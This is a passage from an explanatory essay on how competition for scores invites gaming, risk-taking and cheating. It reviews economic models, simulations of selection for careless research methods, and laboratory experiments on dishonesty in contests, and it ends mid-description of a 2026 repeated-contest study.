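If people game a score because it counts for so much, making it count for less should make it more accurate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less it should count. In their model, an assessor gives each person something that varies in amount, such as a loan, and wants the amount to match the person's natural score as closely as possible. Their numerical example corresponds to the first row of the table, with stakes of 2.

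An assessor who has only seen scores from before anyone had a reason to game will give each mark a weight of 1. Once people start gaming, the average squared error is 1.00, which is no better than ignoring the scores. If the assessor keeps re-estimating the weight from new data until it stops changing, it settles at 0.68 and the error falls to 0.32. But the best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 means the assessor uses the scores almost as well as before, while the reduction in gaming makes the scores noticeably more accurate.

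A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. People game less at that weight, so their scores warrant a weight of 0.74, and the assessor is always tempted to trust the scores more. A dominant search engine might resist, but a college with many competitors probably can't, because it would lose good students to rivals that use the test scores fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition among colleges therefore makes admissions less accurate.

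The advice needs adapting for a contest with a fixed number of places. Multiplying every score by 0.59 doesn't change the ranking, so an agency that hires the ten highest scorers on one test will hire the same ten. The agency has to reduce the test's weight another way, such as by also counting an interview or drawing lots among everyone above a certain mark.

When several measures are available, Frankel and Kartik recommend giving more weight to those that are harder to manipulate. The length of a credit history, for example, is harder to change than the share of credit in use. Doing this well requires knowing how easily people can change each measure. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimate this from data and build people's expected responses into the decision rule.

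The recommendation reverses if the assessor puts enough value on gaming ability itself. An employer, for example, may want people who are good at working out what a client's test rewards. In the numerical example, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the assessor values, the assessor should give the score more weight than re-estimation would (0.68), because stronger incentives reveal who is good at responding to them.

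### Few places and risky strategies

Competitors can also change their scores by taking risks. Fang and Noe (2022), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, argue that contests with few places encourage gambling, which weakens the link between ability and winning. In the model in their 2018 working version, each contestant is either strong or weak and knows which, but doesn't know whether the others are strong or weak. Contestants can make their scores as risky as they like without penalty, as long as no score is below zero and their average score equals their ability.

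Suppose the agency has one job, half of all applicants are strong, and strong applicants average 60 points while weak ones average 30. A weak applicant can translate the test passage cautiously and score 30 every time, or try a daring translation that scores 100 three times in ten and zero otherwise, which also averages 30. A certain 30 may be enough to beat one weak rival, but it is very unlikely to be the top score in a large field.

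If everybody played safe, the job would go to a weak applicant only when nobody strong had applied. The winner would be strong 75% of the time with two applicants and 99.9% of the time with ten. But a weak applicant can half the time copy whatever the strong ones do, and otherwise score zero. The weak applicant then still averages 30 and wins at least half as often as a strong one. In a field that is half strong, at least a third of winners must therefore be weak, however many people apply.

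| Applicants for one job | Chance that the winner is strong if all play safe | Chance that the winner is strong if all can gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

Here, adding applicants improves the winner up to a point and then makes no difference. The winner gets worse only if the extra applicants come from a weaker group. Fang and Noe show that a firm choosing a chief executive can do better by considering only its own managers if outsiders are less likely to be good, even though the best candidate might be an outsider.

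Offering more jobs can help too. Suppose the agency has ten applicants and counts each strong recruit as a gain of 1 and each weak recruit as a loss of 1. If nobody gambled, it would do best to hire five. With gambling, hiring five brings in 3.3 strong and 1.7 weak recruits on average, a net gain of about 1.7. Hiring seven brings in 4.7 strong and 2.3 weak, a net gain of 2.3. With eight jobs, weak applicants have such a good chance of a leftover job that they stop trying to beat the strong ones, and nearly every strong applicant gets in. But the agency also hires three weak applicants, and the net gain falls to 2.0.

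Seven is therefore the best number of jobs, although the agency knows that some recruits won't deserve theirs. Fang and Noe compare this to the "Peter principle", the idea that organisations promote people beyond their competence. Laxer standards improve selection here by leaving out fewer strong candidates, which raises the correlation between being strong and being hired from 0.33 with five jobs to 0.51 with seven. The average recruit is no better, since two thirds are strong in both cases.

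The remedy would fail if fewer than a third of the applicants were strong. Most of those hired would then be weak however many jobs there were, and the agency would do best to hire nobody. For a university that can't add places, Fang and Noe suggest approving more applicants than it can admit and drawing lots among them. When there are far more applicants than places, this reduces gambling without lowering the quality of those admitted.

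The economist Edward Lazear gave nearly the opposite advice in 2004. In his model, luck affects performance but nobody can choose how much, and the employer should raise the standard for promotion to allow for it. Whether to raise or lower standards thus depends on whether the noise in the scores comes from chance or from the contestants' decisions.

Taking a risk isn't gaming, because a fair gamble doesn't change a person's average score. In *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2018), an earlier draft, Fang and Noe mention fund managers who take bigger risks alongside researchers who falsify data and officials who manipulate economic reports. All of them may be responding to competition, but only the fund managers fit the model. Falsifying data usually raises a researcher's average chance of a grant. Cheating resembles a fair gamble only when the chance of detection and the penalty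 are high enough to cancel the expected gain.

### The reply from signalling theory

In all these models, the ability to raise a score may have nothing to do with skill. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) starts from a case where the two are correlated. Employers can see a worker's education but not the worker's ability. According to *Signalling*, a textbook chapter on such models, the key assumption is that education costs able workers less. Education can then reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

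The same reasoning applies to gaming. Suppose a job at the agency is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and memorising a novel takes a good translator 2 units and a poor one 4, because the poor one struggles with the original. If the agency hires people who have memorised three novels, a good translator puts in 6 units for a job worth 10. A poor one would have to put in 12, so doesn't try. The agency hires only good translators, although memorising the novels made nobody better at the job.

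This argument assumes that each further increase in score is easier for a more able person than for a less able one, a condition economists call single crossing. Frankel and Kartik accept the argument, and note that under the standard version of the condition an observer can infer ability exactly from a score despite the manipulation, so giving the score less weight would gain nothing. Their own result requires this condition to fail. With two traits and only one score, the observer can't tell a skilled person who games a little from a less skilled person who games a lot.

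Higher stakes can still stop a test from separating good translators from poor ones if the score has a ceiling. If the job is worth 15 instead of 10, poor translators will spend 12 to memorise three novels, and all applicants will look the same. A fourth novel would separate them again, because poor translators would have to spend 16, more than the job is worth, while good translators would spend only 8. But this can't happen if the test only ever uses three novels.

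Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, find that a winner-take-all contest of this kind with *N* candidates uses up exactly (*N* − 1)/*N* of the surplus it gives out, which is half with two candidates and 90% with ten. The complaint that intense competition is wasteful may therefore be right even when the competition picks the right winner.

### When AI does the routine work

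Signalling works only if the signal is easier for abler people to produce, and AI can remove that difference. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which each person divides effort between creative and routine work. Creative effort raises performance more for abler people, while routine effort raises it equally for everyone. Better AI makes routine effort more productive. The employer wants creative work but sees only total performance, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

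When AI is weak, everyone does at least some creative work. More able people find creative work easier, so they perform better on average, and the contest ranks people by ability, apart from chance. When AI is strong enough, routine work improves performance so much for the effort that nobody does anything else. Everyone then needs the same effort to reach a given level of performance, so the winner is no more able than a person picked at random. In between, the less able become indistinguishable from each other, while the more able still stand out.

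Qiu and colleagues define performance manipulation as responding to competition with more routine effort but no more creative effort. They prove that the least able contestants do this, while more able ones increase their creative effort too. Steeper prizes reduce the number of manipulators because each extra hour of routine work adds less than the last, so someone who badly wants to win eventually does more creative work as well. But routine effort doesn't fall. Someone who used to add ten hours of routine work and now adds fifteen, plus one creative hour, no longer counts as a manipulator. Higher stakes could therefore still produce more gaming in total.

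Qiu and colleagues test parts of the model on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Across 28 competitions held between 2010 and 2021, contestants whom Kaggle rated as experts scored about 3.6 percentage points higher than others in the same competition. The researchers also had language models classify the techniques in code published by about 1,300 contestants as creative or routine. Experts used 1.9 creative techniques on average and non-experts used 0.9. After adjusting for the competition, that gap was about 0.4, and there was no clear difference in routine techniques.

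That fits the assumption that creative work distinguishes able people, but the evidence is indirect. Kaggle's expert rating depends on how many votes a person's published code receives, only about 3% of entries had code available, and the two language models agreed on just 63% of the techniques that the first had labelled creative. The analysis doesn't test the claim about prizes, because it doesn't compare competitions with steeper and flatter prizes. All the competitions took place before ChatGPT. Routine work also isn't always gaming, since careful tuning can make a predictive model better at its real task.

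Qiu and colleagues advise employers to test diagnosis and judgement, where they expect human expertise to keep its advantage. They base part of that expectation on studies of AI models from 2023, which current models have far surpassed. If AI also raises everyone's creative output, redesigning the tests may only delay the point when they stop distinguishing between people.

### What decides the outcome

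Signalling theory and *Muddled Information* differ over how closely gaming ability follows skill. Suppose that honest scores measure skill perfectly, and let *r* be the correlation between skill and gaming ability. Let *g* be the spread of gaming in the scores divided by the spread of skill, which rises with the stakes. Dividing the earlier formula for linked skill and gaming by *i*, with the spread of skill set to 1, gives the correlation between score and skill:

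| *r* | *g* = 1 | *g* = 3 | *g* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 | −0.5 |

As the stakes rise, the correlation between score and skill moves towards *r*. In Spence's case, *r* = 1 and gaming doesn't change the ranking. If *r* is 0.9, the score remains a good guide to skill even at very high stakes. If *r* is zero, the contest becomes more like a lottery as the stakes rise, and if *r* is negative, high scorers eventually tend to be less skilled than low scorers.

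Gaming can make a ranking more accurate because even an honest test measures skill imperfectly. Suppose honest scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with skill, because the test is short and candidates have good and bad days. A contest dominated by gaming is in effect a test of gaming ability, so it will choose better people than the honest test if gaming ability has a correlation of 0.8 with skill, but not if that correlation is 0.5 or lower. With less gaming, scores reflect both honest performance and gaming ability. A little gaming that is correlated with skill can then improve a noisy test, even where a lot would make it worse.

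The models don't specify the value of *r*, which probably varies between contests. Frankel and Kartik expect it to be positive for school tests, because a comfortable home helps pupils both learn and prepare for the exam. They think it could well be negative for online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

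## Simulations in which gaming spreads without intent

In the models above, competitors game the system because they expect to benefit. Gaming can also spread without that expectation if newcomers learn their methods from successful people. A young scientist usually learns how to run a study from a supervisor, and the most influential supervisors tend to be those who have published the most. If careless methods produce more papers, more students will learn them, even when every scientist involved is honest.

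Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, compare the spread of poor research methods to the evolution of the giraffe's neck. Necks grew longer because long-necked giraffes got more food and had more young, and no giraffe had to stretch. The process requires that methods differ, that the differences affect careers, and that students pick up their teachers' methods. At the translation agency, habitual memorisers won more than their share of the jobs, but the next year's applicants were no different. When each generation learns from the last one's winners, the selection repeats and changes the pool of entrants too, so a small advantage can build up.

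### A population of laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, except from replications, which are repeats of published studies. Each laboratory has a level of power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists and starts at 80%. It also has a level of effort, from 1 to 100, which is the care it takes to avoid false positives, meaning positive results for false hypotheses. Effort starts at 75. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

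chance of starting a study in each time step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

false-positive rate = power ÷ (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

A laboratory lasts about 100 time steps on average. If it does only new studies and its power is 80%, these formulas give the following output over that time.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
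| 75 | 62 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as one with an effort of 75. It runs only 60% more studies, and most of the extra papers report false positives. It also makes more true discoveries, because in this model a laboratory can cut effort without losing power, but 88% of its papers are false. Whether it is the worse laboratory therefore depends on the purpose of the contest.

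At the end of each time step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again and opens a copy of the one with the highest score, which depends mainly on how much a laboratory has published. The new laboratory inherits the settings of the one it copies, with an occasional small random change, and no laboratory ever decides to change its methods.

When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so laboratories confirmed every hypothesis they tested. They consider this unrealistic because no real laboratory could get away with it. Reviewers can check some aspects of power much more easily than they can spot false positives. In the more plausible run, power stayed at 80% while effort evolved, and effort collapsed. According to the model's formulas, 36% of new findings are false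 at the starting level of effort and 88% at the minimum.

### Punishing failed replications

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to the model, on terms that strongly favoured it. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and each earned half as much as a new finding. If another laboratory confirmed a finding, the original laboratory gained a further 10% of the finding's value. If the replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum, although it fell more slowly when 50% of all studies had to be replications.

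To find out why, they ran a simpler version with no copying, in which half the laboratories had an effort of 75 and half had 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless ones were lucky enough never to be caught, and these scored highest. The full model copies the highest-scoring of ten laboratories, so it favours the lucky careless ones.

The set-up may make punishment look weaker than it would be in practice. Laboratories choose findings to replicate at random from as many as a million past results, which soon span thousands of time steps. Late in a run, most replications must therefore test the work of laboratories that have already closed and can't be hurt by the penalty. Real replications are more likely to affect scientists who are still working, since about 90% of replications in psychology test work less than ten years old.

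Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model in another programming language. The programmer worked from the written description without seeing the original code, and the original authors joined only later, to discuss the results. The new version reproduced four of the five figures. The fifth showed a run in which the laboratories' tendency to replicate studies could evolve. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that this tendency rose slowly from 1% to about 8%, but a coding error had kept every laboratory replicating at the initial 1%, whatever its own setting. With the error fixed, replications rose to nearly 100% of all studies after about 730,000 time steps, and then declined.

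This surge occurred because a replication earned half a point for certain, while a new study by a laboratory with an effort of 75 had only a 12.5% chance of earning a full point. Laboratories that did quick, careless replications therefore spread. The reward for replication was meant to protect quality, but at first it helped to lower it. As effort fell, false positives became so common that most new studies came out positive, and new work again became more rewarding than replication. The false-positive rate still ended at 67%. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a published correction that left their conclusions unchanged.

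### When care helps a laboratory publish

In the journal version of *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath say they expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort means more output. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, kept both conditions and got a different result. They changed the role of effort, so that a careful laboratory also uses theory and earlier research to choose better hypotheses:

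chance that a hypothesis is true = (*b*₀ + *b*₁ × (effort − 1)) ÷ effort

In the main example, *b*₀ is 1% and *b*₁ is 25%. Hypotheses tested by a laboratory with an effort of 1 have a 1% chance of being true, compared with 23% at an effort of 10. With these values, effort rose over time, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed. But when every laboratory could get hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true without effort, standards collapsed as before.

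This happens because a laboratory that becomes slightly less careful starts testing worse ideas but is still careful enough to reject most of the false ones, so it publishes less. The original model's most important assumption is that care never helps a laboratory publish.

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, a field can still end up careless, depending on where it starts. The good outcome also requires fairly reliable methods. In the main example without replication, a laboratory that takes every care must be able to reduce its false-positive rate to about 8%. Replication alone doesn't produce the good outcome in their model either, but in one example that included theory, making 10% of studies replications moved the field from the bad outcome to the good one.

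Their good outcome is secure only against gradual declines in effort. A laboratory that dropped all care at once would, by the model's equations, confirm every hypothesis and publish more than three times as many papers as its careful rivals. This never happens in the simulations because effort changes only in small steps. A real scientist who discovered a shortcut might cut effort faster.

### Changing what journals and funders reward

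In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) looked for remedies that would work even if universities kept hiring on publication counts. In their version of the model, careful work takes no longer than careless work, and laboratories differ only in their false-positive rate, which starts at 5%. Standards still collapsed, so the result doesn't depend on careless work being faster.

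Publishing negative results helped only when journals treated them almost the same as positive ones. If journals publish 90% of negative results, a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 5% gets about 91 papers from 100 studies, while one that declares every false hypothesis true gets nearly 100. The careless laboratory is ahead by only 9%, but the model copies the most published of ten laboratories, so even a small lead can decide which one is copied. Better peer review also helped little by itself unless it was nearly perfect. Very good but imperfect review kept errors out of journals without making the laboratories more careful.

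Funding had a larger effect. Each study costs one unit of money, and in every time step ten laboratories apply for one grant. Giving the grant to the applicant with the most papers led to runaway false discoveries. Drawing lots slowed the decline but led to the same result, because a lottery doesn't counter the pressure from hiring. Drawing lots only among laboratories whose false-positive rate was below a threshold worked much better. Even a lenient threshold of 30% in many cases cut the share of false discoveries by 60% compared with a pure lottery.

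This remedy assumes that funders can tell how often a laboratory gets false positives, which Smaldino and colleagues admit is hard. It also works less well when grants are large, because a laboratory that wins one early can publish for a long time without another check. Smaldino and colleagues expect all their remedies to help less if careful work is slower, as it was in the original model.

They also tried a milder form of selection. Any laboratory could now be copied, with a probability proportional to its number of papers, so the most published of ten was no longer always the one copied. The results were only slightly less dramatic. In this model, a steady preference for output is enough to lower standards without fierce competition, if it lasts for many generations.

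Funders can also drive the selection. Wu, O’Connor and Smaldino (2022), in *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, describe a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which a company funds scientists whose methods already favour its product. The funded scientists become more productive and pass on their methods to more newcomers, even though the money doesn't change anyone's opinion. Holman and Bruner cite the approval of certain heart drugs as a real example.

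### Talent, effort and the pull of the measure

The laboratories in these models are equally talented and have no wish to do good work. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds differences in talent and a wish to do good work, and varies the intensity of competition. The model has 100 agents, who could be scientists, schools or firms. Talent makes effort easier. Each agent also has a practice, a way of working that lies somewhere between serving the goal and serving the measure.

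Braganza represents the goal and the measure as two directions, usually 45 degrees apart. An agent's practice is an angle *θ* from the measure, which gives:

score = effort × cos(*θ*)

contribution to the goal = effort × cos(45° − *θ*)

An agent who aims only at the measure gets full credit for their effort, but only 71% of it serves the goal. When an agent aims only at the goal, all of their effort serves it, but they get credit for only 71%.

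In each round, a fixed share of agents count as losers. Raising this share from 10% to 90% makes competition tougher, since it lowers the selection ratio from 90% to 10%. Agents adjust their effort, taking into account their rivals' scores and a strong dislike of losing. Some losers then drop out, and newcomers copy the practices of randomly chosen winners. Tougher competition affects effort, talent and practice in different ways:

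- **Effort** rises at first, because agents have to work harder to stay among the winners. When competition is very tough, many agents see no hope of winning and cut back. Those who serve the goal tend to give up first, even if they are talented.
- **Talent** helps agents survive at every level of competition, most clearly when it is tough.
- **Practice** shifts towards the measure, and does so faster when competition is tougher.

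Newcomers inherit their practices but get their talent at random, so selection for talent doesn't build up over time. Assigning talent at random favours gaming. If successful agents also taught newcomers their skills, talent could build up too.

After 100 rounds, average contributions to the goal were highest when about 60% of agents were losers, and they fell when competition was tougher than that. The decline comes mainly from discouragement, because the best level was also about 60% when the measure matched the goal perfectly and there was nothing to game, and about 70% when Braganza switched off the selection of practices. The result therefore gives less support than it appears to for the strongest form of the complaint, that fierce competition gives worse results than mild competition. The peak disappeared when Braganza used a simpler response to winning and losing and a different rule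 for choosing whom to copy, although tougher competition still sped up the shift towards the measure.

Gaming matters more when the measure is worse. In simulations where the goal and the measure were 90 degrees apart, so that effort aimed purely at the measure did nothing for the goal, scores still peaked when about 60% of contestants lost. Contributions to the goal peaked at a much lower level of competition, so an organiser who looked only at scores would make the contest too competitive.

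Braganza also ran the model for 10,000 rounds with agents who cared moderately about the goal. Practices shifted towards the measure but stopped before serving it completely, because agents who contributed too little to the goal lacked the motivation to keep up. Practices stopped at about the same point however tough the competition was, but tougher competition got them there sooner. It also discouraged more agents, and the best level of competition fell to one where about 20% of agents lose. When agents could choose their practices instead of only inheriting them from winners, they gamed less because they cared about the goal, and settled about twice as far from pure pursuit of the measure.

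### From simulation to real science

These simulations show that gaming can spread without anyone intending it, provided that success depends on a flawed measure and newcomers copy the successful. Nobody in the simulated laboratories commits fraud, so the process could be strong in a field with almost no misconduct. But the simulations can't establish how strong it is in any real field, because the results depend on numbers that nobody knows well. One is the share of a field's hypotheses that are true, which Smaldino and McElreath say is currently impossible to calculate accurately. They also did not present a full analysis of how their results change with other settings.

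The speed is even less certain. Each of their runs lasted a million time steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, which is 300,000 years if a laboratory lasts 30 years. They didn't intend the model as a forecast, and standards would fall faster if new laboratories differed more from the ones they copied. In the model, only about one in a hundred new laboratories changes its level of effort. Still, a process that needs thousands of generations would not explain a decline within one scientific career.

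For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. For small effects it averaged only 24% and showed no sign of rising, although methodologists had been calling for larger studies since 1962. Competition for jobs seems to have intensified towards the end of that period. Evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

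The flat trend in statistical power fits the idea that advice can't overcome selection for output. But it doesn't match the simulations, in which laboratories start out careful and get worse. Power may already have been about as low as it could go by 1960, or scientists may have kept their old habits for reasons unrelated to selection. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test whether laboratories that run weaker studies place more of their students in academic jobs. Wu and colleagues report that these models have so far led to relatively little new empirical work.

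## Laboratory experiments on competition and cheating

In a laboratory, researchers can test the incentive effect by deciding at random who competes. They can also help test for selection by letting people choose whether to enter and checking how well each person really did.

### Forty-five tests of one question

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Every design had to use real money, avoid deception, and include one group that competed and one that didn't. They ran all 45 experiments on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 200 per group. They counted every result, so no team could drop a disappointing one.

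Competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups) of −0.085, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.022. Assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time.

A small shift in an average can matter more at the extremes. Suppose that misconduct follows a normal curve and that, without competition, the worst 1% of people commit fraud. The threshold for fraud is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If competition moves everyone 0.085 standard deviations closer to it, about 1.25% of people cross it (1.06% to 1.47% across the confidence interval). Fraud becomes a quarter more common, although the typical person hardly changes. But the experiments measured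 averages, not fraud, and real competition may affect a few people strongly and everyone else not at all.

The effect varied a lot between designs. The standard deviation of the true effects was between 0.17 and 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a normal curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The average may also slightly overstate the harm. The evidence of harm came mainly from the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower. In four designs, people dropped out more often in one group than in the other, and allowing for this shrank the average effect to about −0.065.

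Only 23 of the designs measured cheating or deception. In one, people solved number puzzles for five minutes and earned 10p for each one they said they had solved. Competitors earned another 70p if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival, so lying could win them the contest. Eighteen other designs measured generosity. In one of those, the fastest of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. Keeping the 50p couldn't help anyone win, so it doesn't count as gaming the system.

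Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect depended on the kind of behaviour, on whether the contest paid money or on whether misbehaving helped people win, but they had too few designs of each kind to detect modest differences. The average of −0.085 is therefore an estimate for moral behaviour in general, and the effect on cheating alone could be larger or smaller.

### When people have to compete

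Smaller experiments have looked at cheating more closely. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) gave 119 Australian students grids of 12 numbers and asked them to find the two that added up to exactly 10. After five minutes, the students put their worksheets in a closed box and wrote on a separate slip how many grids they had solved. The researchers compared the slips with the worksheets after everyone had gone home.

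Each student did this under two pay schemes. The piece rate paid one dollar for every grid claimed. The tournament put students in pairs and paid two dollars a grid to whoever claimed more. The other got nothing. The share of students who claimed too many grids rose from 45% under the piece rate to 63% in the tournament. If willingness to lie follows a normal curve, this rise corresponds to a *d* of about 0.46, more than five times the average across the 45 designs. Part of the rise may come from the bigger reward, since a successful lie earned twice as much in the tournament.

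Students also actually solved fewer grids in the tournament. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that people who have decided to lie gain little by solving another grid. Students who did the tournament first also lied more under the piece rate afterwards, so competition may start a habit of lying that continues after it ends.

In *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016) measured skill before anyone had a reason to lie. Their 196 students added sets of five two-digit numbers and learned only after the first round that they would mark their own work. In the second round, 50 students kept a piece rate of 30 cents per correct answer. Another 50 had to compete in pairs, where the student who claimed more correct answers earned 50 cents for each and the other earned 10. The table divides these students by whether they solved more or fewer problems than they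 thought other people had.

| Second round | Problems solved | Extra problems claimed | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, less able | 18.2 | 0.4 | 18.5 |
| Piece rate, more able | 24.0 | 1.0 | 25.1 |
| Contest, less able | 15.8 | 9.6 | 25.4 |
| Contest, more able | 22.3 | 0.9 | 23.1 |

Under the piece rate, students' claims gave a good idea of who was better at the sums. In the contest, the less able students solved six fewer problems on average than the more able ones but claimed two more. An employer who saw only the average claims would have preferred the less able group. However, each group had only about 25 students, and a few very large false claims can raise an average, so the less able students may not have won most of their contests.

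In the models, gaming does the most damage when less skilled people do more of it, as they did here. A weak student may have no way to win except by cheating, while a strong one can expect to win honestly. An earlier experiment by Christiane Schwieren and Doris Weichselbaumer also found that low performers cheated more in a contest. But in the Australian tournament, lying had no apparent link with how many grids a student could solve.

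### Who chooses to compete

People usually choose which contests to enter, and a contest that rewards lying may attract liars. After trying both pay schemes, the Australian students chose one for a final round. About a third picked the tournament, including 40% of those who had lied under both schemes and 24% of those who had never lied. When the researchers controlled for sex, attitude to risk and other differences, students who had lied were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to compete, depending on how a liar was defined.

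Some honest students also entered, and they worked harder when the choice was theirs. Those who had never lied solved an average of 5.0 grids when they chose the tournament, compared with 2.4 when they were forced into it. Because of them, people in the tournament solved about as many grids as people on the piece rate. But the more dishonest entrants would probably still have beaten the more honest ones most of the time. They solved about two fewer grids but exaggerated by an average of 9.2, compared with 1.7 for the more honest entrants, so on average they would have claimed about five more.

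Dutcher and colleagues also let 96 students choose whether to enter the contest, and about 40% did. Those who had lied in the first round were no more likely to enter than the others. The researchers conclude that competing makes people behave worse, but that contests don't especially attract people who are already dishonest.

They suggest that the results may disagree because half of the Australian grids had no solution, and students who had wasted time on them may have felt entitled to lie. Measurement may also matter, because Dutcher and colleagues' students exaggerated by only about half a problem on average in the first round, which makes it hard to tell liars from honest people. With only about 40 entrants in each experiment, chance could also explain much of the difference.

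The contest failed to attract the most able students, as entrants were no better at the sums than students who stayed on the piece rate. Able students who stayed out expected competitors to overstate their scores by about 4.5 problems on average, almost twice the actual 2.4. Some less able students entered expecting little lying from others, then lied heavily themselves. In the Australian experiment, nobody who cited other people's dishonesty as a reason for their choice picked the tournament. A contest can therefore lose skilled entrants because of a reputation for cheating, even if that reputation is exaggerated, and studying only the people who entered would not reveal the loss.

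Even without competition, an opportunity to cheat can attract people. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021) offered people a choice between two similar prediction tasks, only one of which made lying possible. Across three experiments with 2,124 people, those who chose the task that allowed lying claimed more correct predictions. But personality tests may not identify such people in advance. In a field experiment by Vranka, Hudík and colleagues (2020), scores on an honesty and humility questionnaire barely correlated with whether workers chose a pay scheme that let them report their own hours.

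### Before and after winning

In *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort* (Necker and Paetzel, 2022), 379 people in Hamburg competed in pairs at number puzzles. In each pair, whoever claimed more points won €7.50 and the other got €2.50. First-round winners had exaggerated by about three puzzles and losers by about one, which is a selection effect, because exaggerating more made a person more likely to win.

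The winners were also better at the task. They had actually solved between nine and ten puzzles on average, and the losers about six. Cheating accounted for a little over a third of the winners' lead in claimed points, and skill for the rest. So the contest favoured both people who cheated more and people who were more skilled, as the selection formula predicts when skill and gaming are independent. Some honest people probably still lost to less able cheats.

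Everyone then competed again. Losers cheated more than before and winners slightly less, so the two groups ended up about equally dishonest. Some of this would happen even if losing had no effect, because sorting people by a score that includes lies puts those who happened to lie a lot that day among the winners, and they would probably lie less the next time. But this can't be the full explanation, because average cheating across both groups rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 puzzles.

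Necker and Paetzel also varied how hard the second contest was by matching some winners with another winner and others with a random opponent. This made no significant difference to how much the winners cheated. Telling people privately where they ranked among four players raised cheating by about one puzzle, although the ranking earned them no extra money. A public ceremony with plastic medals had no clear effect.

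The psychologists Amos Schurr and Ilana Ritov reported in 2016 that winning makes people more dishonest. In their experiments, winners of a contest later took more money than they were due in an unrelated dice game against someone else. Schurr and Ritov thought winning gave people a sense of entitlement. If they are right, finding more cheats among winners than losers would not show that cheating helped anyone win, since the winners might have started cheating only after they won.

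Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, criticised those experiments for their small samples. Only 23 people rolled the dice in the comparison group, which did not compete, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to that group or the contest. Colman's team repeated the experiment with 259 British students. Half of the competitors faced an accomplice who deliberately scored zero and half faced one who deliberately got full marks, so chance alone decided who won.

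The students then shook two dice under a cup and took 25p from an envelope for every spot. Honest players would have taken £1.75 on average. Winners took £2.13, losers £2.04 and students who had not competed £2.03, so all three groups cheated, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. A second experiment, in which 275 students reported how many heads they got in ten coin tosses, also found no significant difference.

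This is good evidence against the large effect that Schurr and Ritov reported, but it can't exclude a small one. Winners and losers in the dice game differed by a *d* of about 0.12, which is larger than the average across the 45 designs but too small to distinguish from zero with a sample of this size.

### Taking risks and avoiding last place

People can also respond to competition by gambling. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an on-screen tool that let people design their own odds. They could take risks on the same terms as in Fang and Noe's model, but everyone had the same average score. When the researchers added contestants without adding prizes, people took bigger risks, accepting more low scores for a small chance of a very high one. Giving more of the prize money to the top ranks had the same effect.

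Enlarging a contest while keeping the same share of winners did not measurably increase the spread of scores, although the theory predicted that it would. This suggests that people respond more to the scarcity of winning places than to the number of contestants, and it supports Fang and Noe's assumption that people gamble when places are few. But all the contestants had the same average score, so the experiment couldn't be used to test whether gambling helps weaker contestants beat stronger ones.

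The theory predicts the least risk-taking when everyone except the worst performer gets the same reward. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, studied a contest of this kind with 336 students in California. In each round, four players had 100 points each and could invest some of them to win a share of another 100 points, divided in proportion to their investments. After each round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the players. In half of the sessions the newcomer replaced the player who had earned least in that round, and in the others the computer chose a player at random.

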